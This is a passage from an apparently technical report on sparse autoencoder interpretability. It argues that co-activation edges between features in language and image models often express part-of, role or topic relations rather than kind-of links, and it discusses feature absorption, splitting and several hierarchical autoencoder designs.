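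The autoencoders had little training as well. Stecher and colleagues trained them for 4,000 steps of 64 activity vectors, or 256,000 vectors in all. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion, about 31,000 times as many, for a model with only one layer. They found that more data made features sharper and easier to interpret, so some of the odd groupings beneath the sentence-opening carrier could come from undertrained dictionaries. Stecher and colleagues repeated parts of the study with other random starting points and longer training. In those repeats they rechecked the carriers and their effect on the loss, but not the share of edges that failed the token test.

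The most serious limit for the question of kinds is that the study counted only features that fired on at least 0.5 per cent of the sampled tokens, or 100 out of 20,000. Hardly any text mentions corgis once every 200 tokens, so a "corgi" feature would not have been in the graph.

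## The argument from co-activation to a kind-of link

It takes an argument to get from a co-activation edge to a kind-of link. For a "trout" feature beneath a "fish" feature, the argument goes:

1. The "trout" feature rarely fires without the "fish" feature.
2. When a feature fires, its concept applies.
3. So the cases of *trout* lie within the cases of *fish*.
4. So *trout* is a kind of *fish*.

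Trout are fish, so the conclusion is true here. But building a feature graph means applying the same reasoning to thousands of pairs whose relation nobody has checked.

### From firing to falling under a concept

A kind-of link requires that the narrower feature never fire without the broader one, so it isn't enough that this happens rarely. Every trout is a fish, so if "trout" ever fires without "fish", one of the two features must be in error. If "fish" fires on 95 per cent of the inputs where "trout" fires (a containment of 0.95), the other 5 per cent could be errors or real exceptions.

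Small samples also make the ratio uncertain. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) therefore uses the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval in place of the ratio. This is 82.6 per cent for 90 joint firings out of 100, and 88.0 per cent for 900 out of 1,000. The adjustment accounts for small counts but does not correct for an unusual choice of texts.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that co-activation between features depends heavily on the texts used to measure it. Dorrell took an SAE trained on GPT-2 small's activity over web text and ran it on other material. On French Wikipedia, a feature for French loan words was active every time a feature for words like "as" was. On computer code, whenever a feature that responds to islands and beaches in web text was active, so was a feature for stray spaces. A graph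 built from the code would have a perfect edge between these two features, even though neither concept is a kind of the other.

Inferring a link between concepts from when features fire assumes that the features match their labels. Zhang and colleagues checked this in 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with that letter. The tokens it fired on roughly matched the tokens starting with the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it was closer to a feature for "b near the start".

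The child feature must also fire on every instance of its concept. If a "bird" feature fired only on birds in flight, its containment in a "flying animal" feature would be close to 1, and the argument would lead to the false conclusion that all birds, including penguins, are flying animals.

Even two perfectly accurate features leave a gap, because a passage about a keel is not a keel. An accurate "keel" feature fires on a passage *t* if something in it is a keel. Perfect containment in "boat" therefore establishes

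$$\forall t\,\bigl(\exists x \in t\;\text{keel}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \exists y \in t\;\text{boat}(y)\bigr),$$

while a kind-of link requires

$$\Box\,\forall x\,\bigl(\text{keel}(x) \rightarrow \text{boat}(x)\bigr).$$

In the first formula, *x* and *y* can be different things mentioned in the same passage, while the second requires that a single thing be both, and necessarily so.

Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples. Under that definition, co-activation can support a kind-of link, but only between kinds of passages. A passage that mentions a keel may well be a kind of passage that mentions a boat, but it doesn't follow that a keel is a kind of boat.

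They also show that a dictionary can produce a hierarchy absent from the labels. They trained SAEs on overlapping clusters whose labels had no parent-child relations. The region learned for an inner cluster covered 92 to 95 per cent of the neighbouring outer cluster, while the outer cluster's region covered 70 to 73 per cent of the inner one. A co-activation graph could turn that difference into a directed edge.

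### Four pairs with the same counts

Suppose a dictionary runs over 10,000 passages and, in each of four pairs of features, the parent fires 1,000 times, the child 100 times and both together 95 times.

| Child | Parent | Relation | The five passages where the child fires alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| trout | fish | kind-of | errors in one of the features |
| keel | boat | part-of | errors, or a keel by itself in a workshop |
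| goalkeeper | person | role | errors in one of the features |
| offside | football | contextual dependence | errors, or offside in rugby or hockey |

All four pairs have a containment of 0.95, a reverse containment of 0.095 and a lift of 9.5. They also have the same four counts: 95 passages with both features, 905 with only the parent, 5 with only the child and 8,995 with neither. Any other measure computed from these counts, such as the Jaccard similarity (0.09) or the correlation (0.28), is therefore also the same for every pair. A cut-off high enough to remove one edge would remove all four.

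Combining several conditions does not help either. Peng and colleagues keep an edge only if the child fires at least 100 times, fires together with the parent at least 100 times, and fires less often than the parent. They also require a lower bound on containment of at least 0.70, reverse containment of at most 0.50, and lift of at least 5. The four invented pairs fail only because each has 95 joint firings, fewer than the required 100. All four would pass if there were ten times as many passages with the same proportions.

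High containment is still evidence that two features are related in some way, because unrelated features rarely reach 0.95. But if each of the four relations is equally likely to produce these counts, the counts do not change the odds between them. Someone who thought a pair was twice as likely to be part-of as kind-of before seeing the counts should still think so after seeing them.

The goalkeeper edge does support inheritance, like the link from *student* to *person*, but it does not make *goalkeeper* a permanent sort of person.

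Reading the five exceptions, rather than only counting them, could distinguish some of the pairs. For example, a passage about a keel in a workshop would rule out a kind-of link.

### How a sparsity penalty can remove a true link

Two features can also have a kind-of link and never fire together. For example, any token that spells "short" starts with S. The token itself falls under both concepts, so the difference between keels and passages about keels does not matter here, and this should be an easy case for the argument.

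Suppose the network's activity on "short" is *s* + *h*, where *s* is the direction for "starts with S" and *h* is the direction for everything else about the word. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. As with "red" and "triangle", a dictionary with one feature for each direction needs a total strength of 2. A dictionary whose "short" feature has the direction *s* + *h* needs only that feature, at a strength of 1, and can leave "starts with S" off.

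Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens that start with S, and 10 of them are "short". If both features fire on those 10 tokens, their total strength is 990 + 20 = 1,010. If only the "short" feature fires on them, the total is 990 + 10 = 1,000. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity exactly, so the sparsity penalty favours the one with the lower total. The containment of "short" in "starts with S" is then 0, and the graph has no edge between them.

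Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave this effect its name and worked out the general case. They let δ run from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. The "short" feature has the direction *h* + δ*s*, and "starts with S" fires on "short" with strength 1 − δ, so the two contributions still add up to *s* + *h*. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both parent and child, and $p_{10}$ the share with only the parent, the average total strength is

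$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

Raising δ always lowers this cost, provided the child occurs at all.

Many SAEs require every direction to have length 1, but the proof omits this constraint. With it, the total on "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Full absorption still gives the lowest total, but reduces it only as much as the single "red triangle" feature did.

This arithmetic also applies to relations other than kind-of. Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy as any pair in which the child never fires without the parent, so absorbing "face" into "smile" would save just as much. They suggest that researchers might use absorption to recover hierarchies, but these would mix the same relations as a co-activation graph does.

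They also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. When the child appeared only with the parent, the parent's feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. When the child appeared alone 5 per cent of the time, which matches the containment of 0.95 in the invented pairs, absorption was partial. The parent's feature fired at 0.67 on inputs that contained both, compared with 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. A high enough activation threshold would miss those weaker firings and remove the edge.

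### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAE dictionaries by asking Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the model's internal activity, then compared SAE features with the probe.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every such token and no others. But it did not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead.

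The direction of feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Deleting it had a far larger effect on the model's preference for the correct letter than deleting any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect.

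The network therefore represented the fact that "short" starts with S and used it to answer, and the link was missing only from the dictionary's firing pattern.

Splitting can remove an edge too. In another dictionary, one feature fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to interpret, and together they cover the letter, whereas an absorbed feature has gaps that its label does not reveal. But if no feature for the whole letter remains, the graph has no parent for them.

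Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main features are completely off and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

Absorption can also occur between two features that overlap without one being a kind of the other. On the same letter task, Zhang and colleagues found that 99.99 per cent of absorbing features were neither broader nor narrower than the feature they fired in place of. About half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the letter. In one dictionary, the "s" feature missed 682 tokens. On 306 of these, a feature for the fragment "st" fired instead, and that feature also fired on "estanding".

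They also found that when one category includes another, the corresponding features are seldom nested. They examined 58,104 pairs of prefixes in which one includes the other, as every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". Only 0.8 per cent of the pairs had features nested in the same way. In 39 per cent, both prefixes had the same feature.

Containment also depended on how many features a dictionary allowed to be active. As that number increased, the probability that the parent fired when the child did rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. A cut-off of 0.9 would give an edge in all but the sparsest setting.

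### When the children disappear instead

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the reverse outcome, in which the child features collapse into the parent. To predict when this gives a lower loss, they model a family of children that share a parent direction *v*, with each child adding its own component of length α. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty, λ, for each active feature, however strongly it fires.

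Suppose a passage mentions apples, bananas and pears, so that three children of "fruit" are present, and let α be 0.5. The SAE could represent them in several ways:

| Coding | Active features | Squared error | Loss at λ = 0.3 | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one feature per child | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| parent feature only | 1 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| parent feature, plus one for each child's own part | 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

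With *k* children present, using one feature per child costs λ*k*, and using only the parent costs λ + α²*k*. The two are equal at

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

which is 0.375 in the example. Above this boundary the parent alone is cheaper, and below it the separate children are.

The theorem compares only those two options. A co-activation graph needs the arrangement in the last row of the table, where the parent fires alongside its children. The loss for that arrangement is always λ higher than for one feature per child, so it is never the lowest.

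The boundary matched exact calculations on artificial data to within 5.3 per cent in all 30 settings, though this mostly confirms the algebra. Trained Top-K SAEs, a harder test, switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's own parts.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues then took families of nouns from WordNet and measured how well the directions in dictionaries for Pythia-160M matched each parent and its children. The gap between the parent's match and the children's match varied across families as the theory predicts. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. They did not reproduce this correlation when they assigned children at random.

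This is moderate support for the theory. The researchers developed the measure only after finding that their preregistered one depended mainly on family size, and the two layers needed different versions of it. In a further test, pushing the network's activity along a parent's direction shifted its output by the same median amount as pushing it along a child's. The result therefore applies to whole families rather than individual parent features.

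The model's equations also don't depend on whether the relation is kind-of or part-of. Keels, masts and rudders could share a "boat" direction just as apples, bananas and pears share a "fruit" direction, and the boundary would be the same.

### Why a parent and child are unstable together

Dorrell reaches a related conclusion without assuming how the data arose. A dictionary is at a local optimum of the standard SAE loss if no small change to it lowers the loss. A dictionary with a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does cannot be at a local optimum unless the two features have identical directions. Training can lower the loss by moving some of the "dog" direction into "labrador" and weakening "dog" on the inputs where "labrador" fires. "Dog" is always on for those inputs, so it can be weakened slightly without its strength becoming negative.

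Splitting and absorption both remove the instability by making the features mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with features for labradors, corgis and other breeds. Absorption keeps "dog" but confines it to dogs that no narrower feature covers. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since this way of training a dictionary would break up a hierarchy even if the network had one.

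On web text like that used in training, no pair among 3,700 features of the GPT-2 small dictionary violated the condition. The inclusions involving loan words and stray spaces appeared only on other kinds of text.

The condition rules out a containment of exactly 1 but allows one of 0.95. It depends on how strongly one feature can fire while the other is off, not on how often this happens, so a single passage in which "labrador" fires strongly without "dog" could be enough to satisfy it. In an optimal dictionary, any parent and child that still fire together would have some exceptions, although a true kind-of link has none. Satisfying the condition does not guarantee stability, and the artificial pair with 5 per cent exceptions still showed partial absorption.

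Dorrell also predicts that splitting will continue as dictionaries grow. If two features with different directions fire on an input, a new feature pointing at that input can reconstruct it with less total strength. With enough features, the optimal dictionary has a separate one for every direction in which the data lie, and only one fires on each input, so its co-activation graph would have no edges.

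### Parent features that return in larger dictionaries

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues reported that lost parents can come back. They trained Top-K SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They then gave the models single words and looked for features that tracked how the words began. For one of the models, the best feature for words starting with "a" fired on these shares of the words with four longer beginnings:

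| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the "a" feature. The largest dictionary also had separate features for these longer beginnings, but its "a" feature fired alongside them. An edge from "a" to "ab" would therefore be missing at 2,048 features and present at 131,072.

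Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with an example about pets. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a general "pet" feature. With room for two, it learns one feature that combines "pet" with "dog" and another that combines "pet" with "cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

In tests on word beginnings, places and species, features on average matched the categories best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features, at every level of all three hierarchies. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries also had a close match in every larger dictionary. These results are hard to reconcile with features splitting endlessly as dictionaries grow.

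The parents may return in larger dictionaries because more features can be active at once, rather than because of the dictionaries' size. Peng and colleagues raised that limit from 32 in the smallest dictionary to 128 in the two largest. When they gave smaller dictionaries the looser limit, the dip disappeared. This fits the letter results, in which parents fired with their children more often as the number of active features rose.

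The disagreement with Dorrell comes partly from the training objective. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of strength, so firing a parent alongside its child increases the penalty. A Top-K dictionary has no such penalty, so it can fire the parent without increasing the loss when it doesn't need all k active features for something else. Peng and colleagues also assume that a child can be stronger than its parent. Exact absorption would then require the parent's feature to have a negative strength on some inputs, which an SAE does not allow.

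The result so far covers only embedding models. In dictionaries for a language model's activity on single tokens, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at 65,000 features than at 16,000. It is not known whether parent features would return in these dictionaries at larger sizes or with looser limits. Their return would restore only the first step of the argument, because a "boat" feature would fire on passages about keels just as reliably as a "fish" feature fires on passages about trout.

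### Co-activation as a first filter

Co-activation is best defended as a quick way to find candidate pairs. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, far too many to examine one by one. Peng and colleagues' conditions left 154,316 of them, or about one in 56,000. More demanding tests could then sort the remaining pairs into kinds, parts, roles and shared settings.

Some evidence suggests that such a filter finds many real taxonomic links. Zhang and colleagues paired each feature with the most selective feature that covered at least 70 per cent of its tokens. When that broader feature fired on under 1 per cent of all tokens, about 70 per cent of the pairs passed a test for whether the broader term names a category that includes the narrower one. However, one of their examples places Reuters and CNN under news media, although Reuters is an instance of a news organisation,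 not a kind of one. Also, 87 per cent of the narrower features had only a much broader feature above them.

When co-activation is used as a filter, an edge is only a candidate for a kind-of link. Later tests cannot recover true links that absorption and splitting have already removed, so a missing edge is poor evidence that a network lacks a kind-of link. A lower cut-off would recover some partly absorbed pairs but leave more candidates to check, and no cut-off can recover a pair whose parent feature has disappeared.

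Other users may only want to know which features are more general, and for them the first step of the argument is enough. Someone browsing a dictionary for features about football would want to find "offside" beneath "football", whatever the relation between them. Peng and colleagues present their graphs of food and music features in this way, as examples of activation containment and "not an exhaustive taxonomy".

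On the looser reading, an edge means only "more general than", so a feature need not inherit the properties of the one above it. A football match has two teams but an offside does not, and a reader could wrongly infer otherwise from an edge that places "football match" above "offside". "More general" also means only that a feature fires on a wider range of the inputs in one dataset. The edge that placed "wheel" above "car" was therefore correct on this reading, because more of the photographs showed wheels than cars.

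## Which relations appear in published feature hierarchies

Some published feature hierarchies come from counting how often features in an already trained dictionary activate together. In others, an autoencoder learns the hierarchy and the features together, so the training method determines when an edge links two features. The researchers did not sort their edges into kinds, parts, roles and settings, so the sorting below is this report's own, based on the labels and sample texts in the published examples. Reading a label differently would sometimes change the result.

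### Small dictionaries behind a gate

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, began with a clear kind-of link. They argue that a vector which encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog", and they write the narrower concept as a sum:

$$\text{corgi} = \text{dog} + (\text{corgi given dog}).$$

The last term is whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Muchane and colleagues' autoencoder has the same form. A main dictionary scores the broad features and keeps the 32 highest. Each broad feature also has its own small dictionary, often with 16 narrower features, which can fire only if the broad feature is among those 32. The autoencoder keeps one narrower feature from each small dictionary and adds its direction to the broad feature's. They trained it on a billion activity vectors from Gemma-2-2B running on Wikipedia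 articles.

Because of this gate, a narrower feature never fires without its parent, so containment is 1 for every edge and can't be used to tell what an edge means. Training rewards a narrower feature for improving the reconstruction on inputs where its parent is active. A feature for a breed of dog can do that, but so can a feature for a part, an event or a word that appears in only some of those inputs.

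Published feature hierarchies contain several kinds of relation. A "marriage" feature has "divorce", "engagement" and a narrower "marriage" feature beneath it. A divorce depends on an earlier marriage but is not a kind of marriage, and an engagement may not lead to one. "Stanford", beneath "Bay Area", is related to it as a place to an area, which Winston and colleagues list as a part-of relation. Beneath "airports" are "US airport", which is a kind of airport, "airport size", which is a property of one, and a feature for the word "airport" itself.

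Sometimes the label and the input suggest different relations. Muchane and colleagues describe one feature as "US states" and the feature beneath it as "Midwestern states", which looks like a kind-of link. But their example input is "Chicago", a city in a Midwestern state.

### Children that add up to their parent

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each dictionary reconstructs the network's activity by itself, and edges run from a feature in one dictionary to features in the next larger one. In this design, called HSAE, children are a finer replacement for their parent, whereas in the gated design they add detail to it. If $f_p(x)$ is the parent's direction multiplied by its strength, and $f_c(x)$ is the same for a child, training adds the penalty

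$$\Bigl\lVert f_p(x) - \sum_{c} f_c(x) \Bigr\rVert_2^2,$$

summed over all parents. Training also swaps some parents for the sum of their children at random, so that the two become interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, each feature takes as its parent the feature in the smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder vector. The 20 per cent of features with the weakest matches get no parent.

This penalty can be zero for kinds or for parts. Suppose a "boat" feature contributes 2*d* to the reconstruction. If its children are kinds of boat, usually only one is active, so "sailing boat" has to contribute about 2*d* alone. If they are parts, "keel" and "mast" could contribute *d* each. Luo and colleagues found that siblings did not fire together more often than in ordinary SAEs. This does not clearly favour kinds, because these dictionaries work on single tokens, and one token rarely names two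 parts of a boat.

In one tree, a feature for time on the scale of days has three children. One fires on "today" and "tonight", another on "day", and the third on parts of the day such as "morning" and "afternoon". A morning is part of a day, while today is a particular day. All three children could still be kinds of the parent if it represents *words for time within or around a day*. The children of "scientific disciplines" also relate to their parent in different ways. One covers names such as "biology", which is an instance of a scientific discipline, and another covers "science" and "scientists", although a scientist works in a discipline. In a third tree, "written material" covers both documents, which are a kind of written material, and paper, which some documents are made of.

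Luo and colleagues warn that their labels oversimplify what the features respond to, and that a child can fire without its parent. On Gemma-2-2B, the average containment was 0.77 in the middle layer they studied most, compared with 0.66 when they linked separately trained SAEs. On Qwen3-4B, it was only 0.35, compared with 0.31. The training therefore strengthened the links, but the average link in either model falls below the 0.9 cut-off that Grandien and colleagues used.

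They also used a language model to judge 5,000 pairs of features from the texts that activated each one. The question was whether one concept was "a subset or a more specific version" of the other, and the answer was yes more often for HSAE than for the separately trained SAEs. "A subset" is close to a kind-of link, but "a more specific version" could also let in parts, such as "morning" for "day". Adding known part-whole pairs would test whether the model rejects them.

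### Tree SAE and the alignment condition

Cao and colleagues say that containment is not enough. Their evidence includes a time feature that perfectly contains a feature for political parties, and a feature that fires on 20 per cent of tokens. In another dictionary, they found an unrelated pair of features with a containment of 0.98.

They therefore add a second condition. Let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the directions of the parent and child, and $d_c^*$ the "true" direction of the child's concept, all with length 1. The score for a pair is

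$$\min\bigl(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\bigr).$$

Cao and colleagues estimate $d_c^*$ by training a linear probe to distinguish tokens on which the child feature fires from all other tokens. A high score means that both directions point towards the child's concept. The political feature scored much lower with the time feature than the two sensible children did, and the feature active on 20 per cent of tokens aligned poorly with the children they checked.

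Whether the condition also rules out parts and topics is a separate question. In a simple case, let "fish" have direction (1, 0) and let the rest of what identifies a trout have direction (0, 1). Activity on trout tokens is then (1, 1). Suppose "fish" is active at strength 1 on 5 per cent of the other tokens, and none of the other tokens has any activity along (0, 1). Subtracting the average activity on the other tokens from the average on trout tokens gives (0.95, 1), which is a simple substitute for the probe. Its cosine similarity is 0.69 with "fish" and 0.73 with the trout-specific direction, so the pair scores 0.69.

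The calculation is the same for "boat" and "keel", or for "sea" and "rigging" in texts about sailing, because it uses only how strongly each direction is present. The "boat" direction can be as strong in a sentence about a keel as the "fish" direction is in a sentence about a trout. If the parent's strength on the child's tokens were only 0.1, the score would fall to about 0.05. The condition therefore removes weak, incidental firing, like that of the time feature on political words, but part-of and topic relations can still pass it.

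In practice, Cao and colleagues used a stricter version that requires both directions to be among the five best aligned with the probe. This could exclude some loosely related topics, because more specific features would outrank them, but it could also exclude real parents. For a feature that represents "Monday", the parent ranked third, behind a feature that fires on "Mon" and "Poly", which Cao and colleagues interpret as representing numerical prefixes. They use this case to argue that containment is still necessary.

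Their own autoencoder, Tree SAE, is trained to meet both conditions. As in the gated design, a child can fire only if its parent does. The upper layers of the tree must also reconstruct the activity without the lower ones, which pushes a parent's direction towards whatever its children's inputs have in common. When a child stops firing altogether, training can move it to a parent whose inputs have a large accumulated error. None of these steps depends on how the parent and child concepts are related. Tree SAE produced more pairs that met both conditions than the other autoencoders, though Cao and colleagues report that some of its edges still break the alignment condition.

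### Six kinds of autoencoder on images

Grandien and colleagues define the relation more broadly. In their hierarchies, a child is a more specific property of the input "within the scope of" its parent. They include kind-of links, such as tennis under sport, but also count a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis. The racket has a role in the game, as a violinist has in a concert, but is not a kind of tennis. Their other example, a tennis serve, is a step in the activity and therefore a part of it.

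They require that each feature be interpretable and that the hierarchy meet six further requirements. Each has its own measure, which they apply without human labels. If "keel" sat under "boat", most of the measures would accept it:

| Requirement | Measure | Would "keel" under "boat" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| the child is more specific | the child's images are more alike than the parent's | yes, if keels look more alike than boats do |
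| siblings are similar | similarity between their typical images | probably, since keels and masts appear in similar photographs |
| the child implies the parent | containment | yes, if few photographs show a keel alone |
| the parent is at least as strong as the child | share of joint images where this holds | often not in close-ups of a keel |
| the parent often appears with a child | share of the parent's images with an active child | yes, since most pictures of boats show some part |
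| their strengths rise together | rank correlation with the strongest child | less clear, because of close-ups |

Grandien and colleagues checked the measure of specificity on ImageNet, an image collection with a known hierarchy of classes, and 94 per cent of the links passed. This shows that kind-of links usually pass, but not that part-of links fail.

The two measures that compare strengths are the most promising for separating kinds from parts, because a clear picture of a trout is also a clear picture of a fish, but a close-up of a keel may be poor evidence of a boat. Grandien and colleagues similarly point out that a viewer can recognise a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash. They expect the parent feature to be stronger than the child on average, but not in every image.

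Trained dictionaries often fail these measures even for kinds. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to soft absorption, in which both features fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Suppose the strength of a "fish" feature is 1 minus half the strength of "trout". On a blurred photograph of a trout, "trout" might fire at 0.2 and "fish" at 0.9. On a clear one, the strengths would be 0.8 and 0.6. A containment measure doesn't detect the weakening because "fish" is active both times. With an activation threshold of 0.7, only the blurred photograph would count as a fish.

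They applied the measures to six types of autoencoder. The baseline was an ordinary Top-K SAE. Two were Matryoshka SAEs. In one, the first 96 features must reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 288, and so on up to all 6,144, which is meant to put general features first. The other uses a single dictionary but must reconstruct the input at several levels of sparsity, starting with 64 active features. The fourth type sets different sparsity penalties for different groups of features. The fifth, based on matching pursuit, picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. The sixth was the gated design by Muchane and colleagues, the only one with built-in edges.

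For CLIP, most graphs had little below their second level. The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE with several levels of sparsity, which had 1,147 of its 3,341 features at the third level or deeper. Some of that depth may come from near-duplicates, since about 1,700 of its features overlapped heavily with their closest sibling. Matching pursuit gave an empty graph, probably because choosing features one at a time keeps similar ones from firing together. Every type that produced a graph showed soft absorption, with many parents becoming weaker as their children became stronger.

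The gated design did badly on images. Its child features were usually less specific than their parents, and many responded to no recognisable concept. For example, a parent for kitchens and living rooms had children not clearly connected to either. Muchane and colleagues' examples from text are much more coherent, but they chose cases where the narrower feature was strongly active. The comparison is also uneven, because the image version had only 361 broad features, while many of the text examples came from a version with about 16,000.

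In the deepest graph, "birds" has "chickens" beneath it, and "chickens" has roosters, hens and eggs. Roosters and hens are kinds of chicken, but an egg comes from a hen and, once laid, is neither a kind of chicken nor part of one. Angels also appear beneath "birds", probably because of their wings and feathers. A "pool" feature covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, where the same word describes both swimming pools and billiards. The co-activation is real in all three cases, but it comes from dependence for eggs, resemblance for angels and a shared word for pools.

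### Features with several parents

A tree allows each feature only one parent, which forces a choice when two would fit. AG-SAE, the method introduced in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, can give a feature no parent, one or several. For a child *c* and a candidate set of parents *P*, it compares the child's contribution to the reconstruction with the parents' combined contribution:

$$S(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \bigr\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert_2^2}.$$

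Here *z* is a feature's strength, *d* is its direction, and the averages cover inputs on which the child is active. The score is 1 if the parents' contributions add up exactly to the child's. A set of parents is accepted only if it scores higher, by a fixed margin, than every smaller set drawn from it and every other candidate set of the same size. The parents must also fire together on most of the child's inputs, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.

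In the resulting graph for Gemma-2-2B, about 65 per cent of the 30,720 features had no links at all. Of the 7,091 features with parents, 24 per cent had more than one. One of these responds to mentions of an appellant in a court case and has three parents:

- Terms for parties to a lawsuit: every appellant is a party to a case, so this is a kind-of link between two roles.
- Forms of "appeal" and "appellant": this is a kind-of link between words, and the parent also fires on "appeal" outside the law.
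- Expressions to do with appeals in court: this looks like the setting in which an appellant appears.

All three parents fired on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired. The child fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents fired, but on at most 38 per cent of any one parent's tokens. The child is therefore close to the intersection of its parents, as *woman* is the intersection of *human* and *female*. The intersection shows when the child fires, but not which properties it inherits from each parent.

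*When Trees Are Not Enough* compares several methods on the same model, using a language model to judge whether relations were semantically valid. Among features with one parent, 77 per cent of AG-SAE's relations passed, compared with 57 per cent for HSAE and 23 per cent for Tree SAE. For AG-SAE's features with several parents, the figure was 75 per cent. The judging followed the style of Luo and colleagues' test, so a relation could pass without being a strict kind-of link.

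A test on artificial data has a similar limit. AG-SAE recovered the correct parents, or lack of them, for all 24 features, compared with 10 for HSAE and 8 for Tree SAE. But the test counts any feature that must fire for the child to fire as a parent, so "face" would be a parent of "smile" even though a smile is not a kind of face.

### Sorting the food and music graphs

Peng and colleagues drew their edges from a finished dictionary, using the containment, lift and count conditions described earlier. After they removed shortcuts past intermediate features, 114,762 edges remained in a dictionary of 131,072 features. They published two small extracts, one for food and one for music, each with 33 features and 32 edges. Going by the labels and sample texts, the 64 edges divide roughly as follows:

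| Likely relation | Food | Music | Example (child, parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind-of, between things | 17 | 10 | Cheddar, cheese |
| kind-of, between texts | 4 | 0 | calorie-breakdown template, nutritional information |
| made-of | 3 | 0 | hash browns, potatoes |
| role | 1 | 0 | potatoes, food |
| instance-of | 4 | 0 | Burger King, fast food |
| performer in a genre | 0 | 17 | John Coltrane, jazz |
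| work by a performer | 0 | 4 | "Hey Jude", the Beatles |
| other shared topic | 3 | 1 | nutritional information, food |

About half of the edges in the branches Peng and colleagues selected are plausible kind-of links. That share is far higher than in one graph where Stecher and colleagues classed 99.6 per cent of edges as non-taxonomic. But Peng and colleagues selected these branches because they were easy to interpret, so the share in the full graph could be quite different.

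The two extracts differ mainly in their lowest level. Every child of "cheese" and "sausages" is a kind of its parent, while every child of "jazz", "hip-hop" and "country music" is mainly about performers. Jazz is a kind of music, but John Coltrane is not a kind of jazz, so inheritance stops partway down the path from "music" to "John Coltrane".

The relation between some parents and their children depends on how one reads the parent. The "fast food" feature fires on texts about restaurant chains, which makes Burger King an instance of what it represents. Its child "McDonald's burgers" is a product one of those chains sells. If "fast food" meant the food instead, the burgers would be a kind of it, but Burger King would not. Neither reading makes all five of the feature's children kinds or instances of the same thing.

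The links around "potatoes" express different relations. A baked potato is still a potato, but hash browns are made from potatoes. The link from "potatoes" up to "food" expresses a role, as in Guarino's example of the apple. Most readers would readily accept all these links, so they are easy to mistake for a single relation.

These differences concern the things the texts are about. Peng and colleagues' edges are sound as links between sets of texts, since a text about Coltrane is usually also about jazz.

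### Why researchers accept a broad relation

Across the methods, similar-looking edges express quite different relations:

| Child and parent | Source of the edge | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|
| US airport, airports | gated dictionaries | kind-of |
| Stanford, Bay Area | gated dictionaries | part-of (place in an area) |
| divorce, marriage | gated dictionaries | dependence on an earlier marriage |
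| "morning", time on the scale of days | HSAE | part-of, or kind-of between time words |
| political parties, time | containment in a Tree SAE | none |
| hen, chicken | co-activation in a Matryoshka SAE | kind-of |
| egg, chicken | co-activation in a Matryoshka SAE | dependence on the hen that laid it |
| angel, bird | co-activation in a Matryoshka SAE | resemblance |
| billiards, pool | co-activation in a Matryoshka SAE | shared word |
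| appellant, party to a lawsuit | AG-SAE | kind-of between roles |
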